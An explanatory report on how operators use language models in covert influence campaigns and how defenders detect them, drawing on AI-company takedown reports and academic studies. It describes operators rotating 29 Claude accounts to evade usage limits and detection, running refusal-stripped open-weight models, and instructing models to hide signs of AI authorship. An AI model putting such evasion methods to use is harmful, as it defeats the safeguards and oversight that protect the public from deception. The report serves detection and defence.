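# How operators control LLM-driven influence campaigns and how defenders can detect them

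## What is an LLM-driven influence campaign, and how do we know about it?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political movements and private firms working for clients all run such operations. The people or teams who run an operation are called its operators. Older operations relied on paid writers and networks of fake accounts. Some operators now also use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude that produce text in response to instructions. Operators use them to write posts and articles, and for office work such as planning documents and staff contracts.

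Much of the public evidence comes from takedown reports, which platforms and AI companies often publish after removing the accounts behind an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine such cases, with operators in Russia, Iran, Turkey, Kenya and elsewhere.

Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public discourse with intent to deceive or covertly influence people, typically while concealing the origin, sponsor or coordination. This concealment separates them from ordinary campaigning, which can be just as one-sided. The claims an operation spreads may be true. "LLM-driven" mainly means that a model writes the text, and a person may still decide what it argues. In the Kenyan case, one person chose the political message before using Claude to write tweets in batches of 50.

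### One post, from order to work report

In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI traced a campaign against American data centres to what was probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. The team aimed to spread among Americans the claim that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills.

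An operator then typed a prompt (the instructions and material given to a model) in Simplified Chinese and asked for output in English. One request was for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power plants bid to be available when demand peaks. The facts came from a legitimate regional newspaper. The campaign operator asked ChatGPT to stress that data centres and AI applications were driving up prices and that ordinary households would end up paying. ChatGPT generated the comments and pictures.

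Some teams check the output before posting it. OpenAI described no such step here, but Anthropic found a formal one in a network aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. Correctors sent content to managers, and a committee had to approve it.

In the data-centre campaign, accounts posing as Americans posted the material on X with hashtags such as #capacityauction and links to real news stories. Operators usually then amplify a post by using other accounts they control to reply to it or repost it, so that it looks popular. One of the team's documents, about Facebook, recommended such interactions.

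The team also used ChatGPT to draft and polish reports on its objectives and on how it expected platforms to enforce their rules. Such reports are very useful to investigators because they set out the plan in the operators' own words, but the people who write them have every reason to make themselves look good to a boss or client.

### Who sees what

No single observer can follow a post through all of these steps. The AI company sees the prompts and the model's answers, so it may learn of a campaign while the operators are still planning it. Anthropic writes that it can no longer see an operation once it goes live. In a Bangladeshi case, it counted at least 1,500 fabricated headlines but could not identify all the channels that had published the material. A company's record of prompts can also have gaps, because operators may use different AI models at different points in their work, as OpenAI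 noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

The social platform can see when each account was created, where it logs in from, and which other accounts it interacts with, but usually not who wrote the text or with what tool. Outside researchers, such as journalists and academics, mostly have the public posts and websites, though they sometimes have human sources that no company has. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that tracks the Russian mercenary group.

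Investigators therefore borrow from one another, for example by matching generated text to public posts. OpenAI relied on public posts for some of its June work. It found a set of X accounts falsely claiming that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data, but none appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The company linked them to a campaign it had already found because they reposted that campaign's material and quoted the same post as its accounts within hours of them.

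*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) provides a common vocabulary for keeping these kinds of evidence apart. It distinguishes who is behind a campaign, what deceptive techniques the campaign uses, and what its messages contain. François, who worked at the social media analysis company Graphika, observed that American public debate focused on the actor, technology companies on behaviour, and governments on content. Any reader can judge content, but platforms know far more than anyone else about actors and behaviour, and some of their rules stop outsiders from collecting the data needed to check for themselves.

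The distinction matters because a platform can act against an operation without judging the opinions it spreads. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in 2019, it said it did so because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts, not because of what they had posted.

### Measuring how far a campaign spreads

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale to describe an operation's reach. Ben Nimmo, who now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020. It has six categories, and an operation is rated higher as its content spreads to more platforms, into more communities and finally into the mainstream media and politics. The table shows the categories alongside the eight cases that Anthropic rated.

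| Category | How far the content has travelled | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Political tweets in Kenya |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or several communities on one platform | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency; an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia; the MEK-aligned network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian state institutions; fake news in Bangladesh; an operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
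| Four | Pickup by media outside the social platforms | Russian-directed radio in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent figures | None |
| Six | A policy response, some other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

How much a campaign publishes does not affect its category on this scale. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but is still in Category Two, because Anthropic found no sign that the articles had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

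The boundaries between categories leave room for judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. The MEK-aligned network also used several platforms, as well as television and radio, but Anthropic put it in Category Two. The ninth case, in which staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to prepare copy, has no rating, even though Anthropic found that content distributed by state media had the widest genuine reach.

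A high category on the Breakout Scale also doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Brookings, the American think tank that published the scale, presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six frameworks and finds that all of them involve some speculation, because it is so hard to show that a campaign directly caused an effect. It says the Breakout Scale gives clearer practical guidance than most. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) likewise treats the influence of AI-assisted foreign campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

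According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the scale works for campaigns that need to go viral but is less useful for others. It seems poorly suited to the UAE-linked operation, whose operator ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, where reaching a few diplomats would matter more than reaching a large audience.

### How far to trust a takedown report

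Takedown reports cover only the campaigns that somebody caught. An operator can hide its activity from AI companies by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run independently of its developer. OpenAI noted in June that a Chinese strategy it had described earlier in the year relied on such models, and that it did not know why these two teams had chosen ChatGPT instead. The published cases don't show how many campaigns use open-weight models, or whether those campaigns resemble the ones that were caught.

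Companies also choose which cases to publish, so the cases are good evidence that a technique exists but poor evidence of how common it is. Anthropic says in its report that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Two of the nine cases involved an advertising or marketing firm doing influence work alongside its ordinary business, but we can't infer the size of the market from that share.

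Some of the most striking figures come from the operators. The Istanbul company behind the Malaysian platform marketed it as "military-grade", and its dashboards showed engagement in the millions for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify those numbers, which came from the seller's own software. Low figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement, but it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and no one can know how many of those would have failed anyway.

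Anthropic's otherwise careful report contradicts itself about whether ghost-written testimony was delivered at the UN. Its list of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study Anthropic writes that it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

Readers can be more confident in a finding when someone outside the company has also reached it. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved in the Central African operation, and X had apparently suspended the accounts spreading the data-theft story independently of OpenAI. But the AI company keeps the prompts, so readers have to trust its account of them.

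### The dispute over OpenAI's June 2026 report

OpenAI's June report covered two groups of ChatGPT accounts. One belonged to the data-centre team, and the other produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. By OpenAI's account, almost nobody paid attention to either campaign. It put the tariff campaign in Category One. For the data-centre campaign, it printed no category but wrote that it had found no "meaningful breakout". The security news site CyberScoop, in *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT*, reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns.

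The report nevertheless came out during a political fight. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) recounts that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had already blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of the opposition to data centres, and the chairman of a House committee had asked for a briefing on Chinese influence. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, had accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government, which both denied. O'Leary later conceded that he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit.

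Critics objected mainly to how others would use the findings. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the report a boon for Republicans who wanted to blame foreigners for hostility to AI, and a convenient story for developers facing local resistance. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* predicted that such reports would reinforce the foreign-interference story regardless of their conclusions. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI, which was raising money to build data centres, was not neutral.

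OpenAI had anticipated some of this. It called the debate legitimate, and Nimmo told reporters that the debate predated the operation and that there were no signs the operation had succeeded. But the company also described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership and of what it calls "democratic AI". OpenAI has an interest in promoting that view, and a reader can set that view aside without doubting the findings about the accounts.

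Outside evidence supports OpenAI's assessment that reach was modest. In WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, Dina Sadek of Graphika reports no organised or large-scale foreign campaign about data centres, with two partial exceptions. One was a network of AI-generated avatars that mentioned American technology companies only occasionally. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may exist just to make money. Domestic voices were leading the conversation. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much." A few cartoons that people ignored also cannot explain why 71% of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed data centres in their own communities.

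François's distinction resolves much of the dispute. The case against the data-centre team rests on actor and behaviour, because people in China used fake accounts to pose as Americans. Much of the content came from legitimate reporting. A fake account repeating a claim about electricity prices does not make the claim false, and a resident who makes the same claim at a council meeting is not part of an influence operation.

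Later coverage dropped or played down those qualifications. OpenAI had described a private company that probably worked for provincial clients. Five days after OpenAI's report, FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, described the operators as working "on behalf of Beijing". In August, Axios ran the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), although the article noted that the June campaigns had failed to catch on.

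A later study by Alethea, a threat intelligence company, had the same problem. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) accepted that the foreign posts Alethea catalogued were real, but found that nearly all of them translated or reposted the work of American journalists and researchers. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise "would be dishonest". Its published analysis had warned that such activity could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects if left unchecked.

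## How do operators tell the model what to write?

An operator who wants one comic strip can ask for it, as the data-centre team did, but an operator who needs hundreds of posts has to make most of the decisions beforehand. In the published cases, operators do this in four main ways. A batch request sets the number of items and the message they should carry. A fixed output format sets the parts each item must have. A persona record describes the invented person who is the supposed author. A standing doctrine file gives the campaign's purpose, and the model works from it in every session. Operators often combine these methods.

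How the operator and the model divide the work matters to defenders because the features an operator specifies tend to recur across a campaign's output, while those left to the model tend to vary.

### Ordering posts in batches

In the simplest case, the Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets. According to Anthropic, the operator supplied talking points and hashtags and told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots comment. Claude returned the tweets with character counts and, in several sessions, a button for copying the whole set. Many of the tweets praised Opiyo Wandayi, Kenya's energy minister, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election.

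In this operation, the operator decided almost everything except the wording. They often supplied topics and drafted tweets that they wanted Claude to make sound more human. Anthropic concluded that the operation benefited from Claude mainly because it could produce content in volume and make it appear authentic.

Because the political message was separate from the rest of the template, the operator was able to reuse the template word for word, under a marketing name, to promote retail brands. In one job, Claude turned a promotional broadcast into tweets that looked spontaneous, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic could not identify the organisation behind the political work. It found no government involvement but thought the operation was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. It also noted that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers for similar work.

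Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, gave the model a larger role. According to OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025), the company first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about politics and suggest themes for replies. It then asked for comments in bulk on each theme, typically of no more than ten words. ChatGPT helped choose the themes but not which political side to support. The comments typically praised President Bongbong Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte.

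The team behind the 2026 tariff campaign gave similar orders, asking for a set number of comments with short character limits and a colloquial tone. OpenAI also found a rule that cartoons could show President Trump but nothing representing China or its leader, Xi Jinping.

In all these cases, a person seems to have submitted each request, but the Bangladeshi operator automated the process. A custom program contacted Claude directly and requested 15 headlines, 3 detailed fabricated stories and 15 prompts for an image generator on every run. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Anthropic counted 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which would have taken about 100 runs.

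The operator wanted the stories "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers with limited literacy to follow. All the stories favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, and many accused its opponents of being foreign agents. Within those limits, Claude apparently had to invent the events as well as write the sentences. This operator left much more to the model than the one in the Kenya case did, although both ordered a fixed number of items.

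Operators may want many versions of one message because people come to see a claim as truer when they meet it repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes this as the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited it by having many accounts paste identical text, a tactic known as copypasta. With a batch request, an operator can instead give each account its own version.

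### Fixing the format

Automation also depends on the model returning text in a layout that a program recognises, so that the program can put the headline, story and image prompt in the right places. In the Bangladeshi operation, the text moved through fixed cloud-storage folders, other tools converted it to audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. Anthropic found that this system needed very little human attention once it was running. The French agency's network of fake news sites also used a fixed article format to support automation.

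If operators specify only an article's format, the model still chooses the words and the order of the argument, and may choose which facts to leave out. Operators therefore need to specify the slant separately.

Fixed formats are also normal in honest work. A Russian state-media employee asked Claude for tickers, screen captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines, which are television formats that would look the same in any newsroom. The requests were significant because the source material came from Russian newswires, the foreign intelligence service and the Defence Ministry. If an AI company flagged every request for uniform articles, most of the users it flagged would be publishers and marketing departments.

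### Keeping an invented person consistent

A model can write a batch of 50 tweets without memory, but it needs memory to argue with strangers from the same account for months, because the account's biography and opinions have to stay consistent.

In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation that ran 100 personas on Facebook and X and appeared to be a commercial service selling influence to clients in several countries. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the operators kept the personas in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can look it up. This let them track and update each persona's attributes, past interactions and assigned themes across many accounts at once.

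Claude wrote replies in each persona's voice and native language, and composed prompts for two image generators. It also decided when an account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The operators had set each persona's identity and beliefs in advance, and left moment-to-moment decisions to the model. They also gave it some rules of conduct, such as responding with humour or sarcasm if another user accused an account of being a bot.

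The service ran at least four campaigns on this system. One promoted the UAE as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others dealt with energy security in Europe, Iranian cultural identity, Albanian politicians and Kenyan development projects. The personas mostly took moderate positions, and the operators cared more about keeping accounts active for a long time than about going viral. The Hacker News reports that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though some of that engagement may have been no more than a like. Anthropic could not establish who was behind the service, but the campaigns resembled state-backed ones.

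Structured persona files are older than this case. In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm, a set of fake accounts controlled by software. A deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised the software's development in 2022. In 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT staff, had access to the bot farm.

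The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with American, Dutch and Canadian partners, explains how the Meliorator software worked. An operator chose an archetype for a new account, and the software filled in a matching location, ideology and biography. The developers called the resulting identities "souls". A separate tab held "thoughts", scripted actions such as liking, reposting or commenting that one soul or a group of them could carry out.

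Meliorator made three types of account. Accounts with full profiles did most of the posting. Those with almost empty profiles mainly liked what others had shared. The third type, which the software built from collected data, gathered followers and repeated disinformation from elsewhere. One fake American, "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, posted a video in which Vladimir Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russian forces.

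The archetype determined the topic and framing of an account's messages, much as a persona record does for a language model. But the advisory from the FBI and its partners named no language model, and the clearest use of AI it described was for profile photos. The software could receive direct messages but usually avoided answering them, because a conversation would have required responses in real time. Operators already had persona files, but by 2025 a model could do more with them. Claude could write to real users in character and choose when to do it.

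Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network that may show what happens when operators give the model loose instructions. Its roughly 400 X accounts wrote replies supporting the Trump administration, often opening with phrases such as "As a conservative" or "I'm a proud Arizona Republican". After the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" from the Jeffrey Epstein files, some accounts in a cluster of about 140 defended the decision while others attacked the president and the attorney general. One account had both praised and condemned the television presenter Rachel Maddow. Some posts conflated a bill on proof of citizenship for voters with the separate issue of transgender athletes.

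Alethea concluded that the models were following the wider online conversation rather than a strict script. The evidence fits that conclusion, but Alethea's researchers could see only the posts and did not know who ran the network or what the prompts said. An operator might instead have wanted accounts on both sides.

### Giving every session the same mission

Persona records keep one invented person consistent, but the operator linked to UAE officials needed consistency across several very different kinds of work. The operator ran Claude on a private platform as a character called "Deadshot", whose setup included a master doctrine file. Anthropic quotes the mission in that file as "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The same instruction applied in hundreds of sessions.

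One person used this arrangement to manage five lines of activity: a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, a front organisation publishing human-rights reports under a copied identity, the ghost-written UN testimony, profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament and of prominent journalists, and dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The file gave the purpose of all five. Claude still had to work out what a human-rights report or a profile of a politician should contain, subject to extra rules for particular jobs, such as a ban on mentioning the UAE in either of the two UN speeches.

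Keeping the mission in one file also put a lot of evidence in one place. The file listed senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic, which linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence, could see from the file what the operator wanted and whom the operator was trying to please, which it could not have learned from a single tweet.

The Iranian case involved doctrine of a different sort. Anthropic removed three accounts whose users worked within or for three state propaganda institutions:

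- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which runs Iran's cultural attachés abroad
- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, whose "cognitive warfare" command room operated from a seminary in Mashhad
- the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization

All three tied their work to a state doctrine called Jihad al-Tabyin, or "explanatory jihad", which treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. The doctrine's language appeared in their sessions with Claude and in their planning documents. They then used Claude to turn the doctrine into manuals for running the operations, setting up personas, deciding when to amplify a message and giving early warning of trouble. One user at the culture organisation wrote that the attachés' job was "not to be the narrator, but the director".

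The UAE operator's file contained instructions for a model, while the Iranian manuals mainly described how an organisation should work. The Mashhad command room had dozens of activists to instruct. Its "content factory", named Manjanegh (Catapult), had them repackage the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. Claude also adapted official bulletins for different audiences in six languages, and the planners hoped to reach 20 languages.

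The culture organisation's planning documents set out a nine-part international influence portfolio, but documents like these don't prove that the plans were carried out. Anthropic did find some of the wider operation's content on channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, including on the domestic messaging app Eitaa, so at least part of the work went beyond planning.

### One site before and after it adopted AI

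Takedown reports rarely show how much difference a model made, because nobody measured the same operation without one. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could compare a Russian-linked website, DC Weekly, before and after it switched to AI, because they had collected almost everything it published.

Linvill and Warren (2023) had already investigated the site in *Infektion's Evolution*. It posed as a Washington news outlet with 17 journalists, none of whom appeared to be real. The biography of its "senior political correspondent" used a photograph of an unrelated author. Early technical records connected the site to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who had fled to Russia. The site's purpose was to lend respectability to planted stories, such as the false claim that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier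 in New York. Thousands of ordinary articles around these stories helped the site pass for a newspaper.

Until 20 September 2023, the site copied those ordinary articles from other outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and RT, and sometimes replaced the source's name with its own. From then on, new articles had original wording but used the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories elsewhere. One published that day included a disclaimer saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

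The operators published other articles with notes that revealed parts of their instructions. These notes described a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, or a framing that favoured Republicans and cast Democrats in a bad light. The operators had also asked the model to score possible source articles for importance. In two leaked explanations, the model gave a score of 75 to a story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency and the same score to a story about a threat to police officers. Wack and colleagues think these scores helped the operators choose what to rewrite, but could not tell whether the choice was automatic.

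The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, daily output was 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. They chose that baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing against the slump would have exaggerated the effect. In a separate test, they also found a significant jump in weekly output at the switch.

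AI is a plausible reason the site published more, but the timing doesn't prove it. Copying an article was already quick, so AI rewriting alone doesn't obviously explain the increase. Automated scoring might explain it if choosing articles had been the slow step. Wack and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that the operators hired people or changed their plans at the same time.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of those shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share for topic i. Entropy is zero if an article is entirely about one topic and rises as its content spreads across more topics. A second model scored articles from June and October on how well they matched statements such as "The text mentions guns".

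| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average topic entropy | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Entropy was lower before the switch for every number of topics the researchers tried, from 4 to 48. Coverage of guns and crime still increased after they accounted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel, which they needed to check because Hamas attacked Israel that October. But they averaged the entropy of individual articles, so the result shows that a typical article mixed more topics after the switch, and is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range. The site also drew more on Fox News and used a wider set of Russian state outlets. Wack and colleagues argue that AI made this possible, since a model could translate the Russian material and add the desired slant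 to mainstream reporting. They also acknowledge that the shift in topics may have been accidental.

A survey experiment on persuasiveness used ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period. The 880 American adults in the analysed sample rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and credibility ratings did not differ significantly either.

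The null result suggests that the operators could publish far more without losing much quality, though a test of 20 articles about one war does not prove that the two sets were equally persuasive. The model's articles were compared with ones people had written for The Gateway Pundit, RT and similar outlets, so by this measure the model roughly matched working propagandists and partisan journalists. That was in 2023, and current models are much stronger.

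### What shared instructions leave behind

The UAE operator and the Kenyan operator each worked alone. Shared instructions matter more when several people produce the content. Anthropic observed that with central files and fixed batches, these people never had to coordinate or even know that the others existed. In the MEK-aligned network, shared memory files listed banned words and approved sources, and every workspace followed the same playbook, although the accounts showed no sign of coordination.

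Operators do not need AI to run a campaign through written instructions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in which such instructions passed between users thousands of miles apart. Instructions are easier to enforce with a model than with people, though, because a model does not need to be trained or persuaded to follow them.

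An investigator who looks only for contact between the operators may therefore find nothing. The content is a better place to look. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes a campaign of short comments promoting Rwanda's ruling party before the 2024 election as a case of "theme and variations". A language has a limited number of synonyms and sentence structures for making one short point. A model can produce more variations than a person would, but the more it produces, the more likely they are to resemble each other.

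Alethea saw this in the network of X accounts it studied. The wording of the replies varied, but those about the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, kept calling her "honest" and "transparent". The company still found the network harder to detect than ordinary copypasta, because its software could no longer match identical posts. The repetition may look like a coincidence in two paraphrased replies but can become clear across several hundred on the same subject. Collecting the posts in one place is therefore important, but it is difficult when an operator spreads a batch across accounts. For example, OpenAI matched six of the seven tweets from one Russian-language user's prompt to six different X accounts.

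Operators sometimes publish their instructions to the model by accident, as happened at DC Weekly. According to VOA, the American broadcaster, Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed Rwanda's use of AI after some of the messages given to ChatGPT appeared on X. Such leaks are excellent evidence, but they occur only when someone publishes text without checking it.

The Kenyan template produced posts for retail brands as well as for a minister, so even a perfect match between the template and a post would only connect the post to the person who used the template. It would not show whether the post was covert politics or an advertisement.

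## What do operators filter out before posting?

A language model's output often includes text an operator doesn't want to publish, such as a refusal or a closing note about how the model followed the instructions. Someone working in a chat window can copy only the useful part, but a program that posts the model's output automatically will publish all of it unless the operator has added a filter. Several early campaigns apparently had no filter.

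### Refusals and leftover instructions

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found a network of software-controlled Twitter accounts by searching for ChatGPT refusals. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline requests that broke its usage policies, and the standard refusal identified the writer as an AI language model. A search for "as an ai language model" in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

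Most of those accounts were probably not bots. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand, 76 seemed to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of which was called fox8.news. The researchers used these links to identify the "fox8" botnet, made up of the 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of the sites. These were about one in eight of the accounts that had posted the phrase, and they mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

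Yang and Menczer explain that bots without a suitable filter can accidentally post ChatGPT's refusals. Their search could only find bots that had made this mistake, so it doesn't show how many others were using ChatGPT at the time.

A Russian operation on Telegram posted a refusal that revealed more. OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) describes how the operators used its models to debug code that was apparently meant to automate posting. They then generated replies to particular Telegram posts and seem to have published them from at least a dozen accounts. The English replies were written as if by Americans on both sides of politics. Quartz quoted one in which the model identified itself as an AI language model and then declined to play "a 57-year-old Jew named Ethan Goldstein". Anyone reading the channel could see that a model had written the comment and what name, age and religion the operator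 had picked for the persona.

The Record also reported that Bad Grammar had posted the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) attributed such slips to human error and noted that operators published refusals on their websites as well as on social media.

The largest collection of leaks comes from CopyCop, a network of fake American, British and French news sites with close technical ties to DC Weekly. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, counted more than 19,000 articles on these sites by March 2024, excluding DC Weekly's own. On one site, over 90 articles still contained the same instruction to rewrite the text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". All of them drew on the French news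 organisations La Croix and TV5Monde. Recorded Future inferred that the operators probably had a separate prompt for each source they copied.

Another leftover note, like those at DC Weekly, specified who should look good and who should look bad. An article about NATO weapons ended with a note that the translation had a conservative tone "as requested by the user". In another case, quoted by The Next Web (2024), the operators published the model's closing note that it had left out "the requested cynical tone and biased context".

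Here the operators had written down the slant, which an analyst normally has to infer by comparing many articles with their sources. The leaks also suggested that nobody read the articles before they appeared, which fits with the sites' hourly uploads. Recorded Future cited both facts when it judged that part of the production was very likely automated.

CopyCop later changed models, but the leaks continued. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found that the operators were probably running versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 model on their own servers. Other developers had altered these versions to rarely refuse requests. Even so, an article from February 2025 began with a statement that the model could not visit websites and that its knowledge cutoff was January 2023. Another article included a reply that the source text was unclear, along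 with a question about what to put in the JSON that the operators wanted.

Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions generally. If so, the operators had reduced leaked refusals but made other leaks more likely. The company used the knowledge date in the model's output as a clue to which model the operators were running, though it cautioned that such dates are unreliable.

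One of the 2025 leaks is harder to explain as neglect of filler. Like DC Weekly, CopyCop's sites surround their planted stories with ordinary news, and in 2024 Recorded Future described the planted stories as written by people. In June 2025 a site called Silver City News published an "exclusive" about Russian plans for a huge attack on Ukraine, and other pro-Russian outlets spread it. The story ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". So the network failed to check properly even a story that it wanted people to notice.

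### Removing the marks of AI writing

Besides plain mistakes such as refusals and leaked prompts, operators have begun to remove features that are correct English but that readers associate with AI. The best-known is the em-dash, the long dash that ChatGPT was using heavily by 2025. In October of that year, OpenAI reported that a scam network had either asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes or removed them by hand before posting. The same report described a campaign, probably from China, whose posts still had them. OpenAI named the campaign "Nine—emdash Line", a pun on the nine-dash line that China draws around most of the South China Sea.

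An operator can tell the model not to use dashes, or a person can remove them from the finished text. OpenAI's "either" covers both of these methods. A third method is an automated check, in which a separate program examines the finished text and corrects or rejects it. This is called a consistency check if the program compares the text with a set of rules, a persona or earlier posts.

All three methods can produce the same published article, but they fail in different ways. A model may ignore an instruction, a person may get tired or skip an item, and a program applies its rule even where the result makes no sense. The method can also affect quality. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* found in an experiment that propaganda from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, became more persuasive when a fluent English speaker edited the prompt, selected the best outputs, or did both.

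Two influence operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report show how hard it can be to tell these methods apart. The first, "Trolling Stone", defended the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev. At least one of its published articles was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but without the em-dashes. OpenAI took this as an attempt to hide the use of AI, but did not establish who or what had removed them. It did find some prompts with a different instruction, to write content that would meet Meta's guidelines.

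The second operation, "No Bell", placed articles about African politics on news sites across the continent and probably came from Russia. Its user sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes and write like a human journalist. The user also passed on changes from a manager, so humans edited the text too. In one article, however, ChatGPT put an em-dash after "ceasefire", and the version on a Ghanaian news site was garbled, with its dashes missing.

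The garbling suggests that nobody reread the text after the dashes were removed. A hurried person or a crude find-and-replace could have removed them, or the news site's publishing software might have dropped them. OpenAI could spot the change only because it had the original. An outside reader would have seen a clumsy sentence in an article without em-dashes, and many human journalists write such articles.

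Other operators told the model to leave out telltale signs. According to Anthropic, the Russian coordinator behind the radio operation in the Central African Republic told Claude to drop its usual formatting habits so that the news items would not read as AI-generated. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who prompted ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any linguistic sign of their origin. They were generating comments, mostly in English, to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel.

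That instruction could only affect text that went through ChatGPT. An article on the institute's website, which OpenAI's models had not written, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname in Germany because of its parties' colours. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic language. A Telegram channel connected to the operators, which posed as an American outlet, advertised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Even when a campaign's posts are in fluent English, its profiles and older web pages are worth checking for similar errors.

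### Filtering the message

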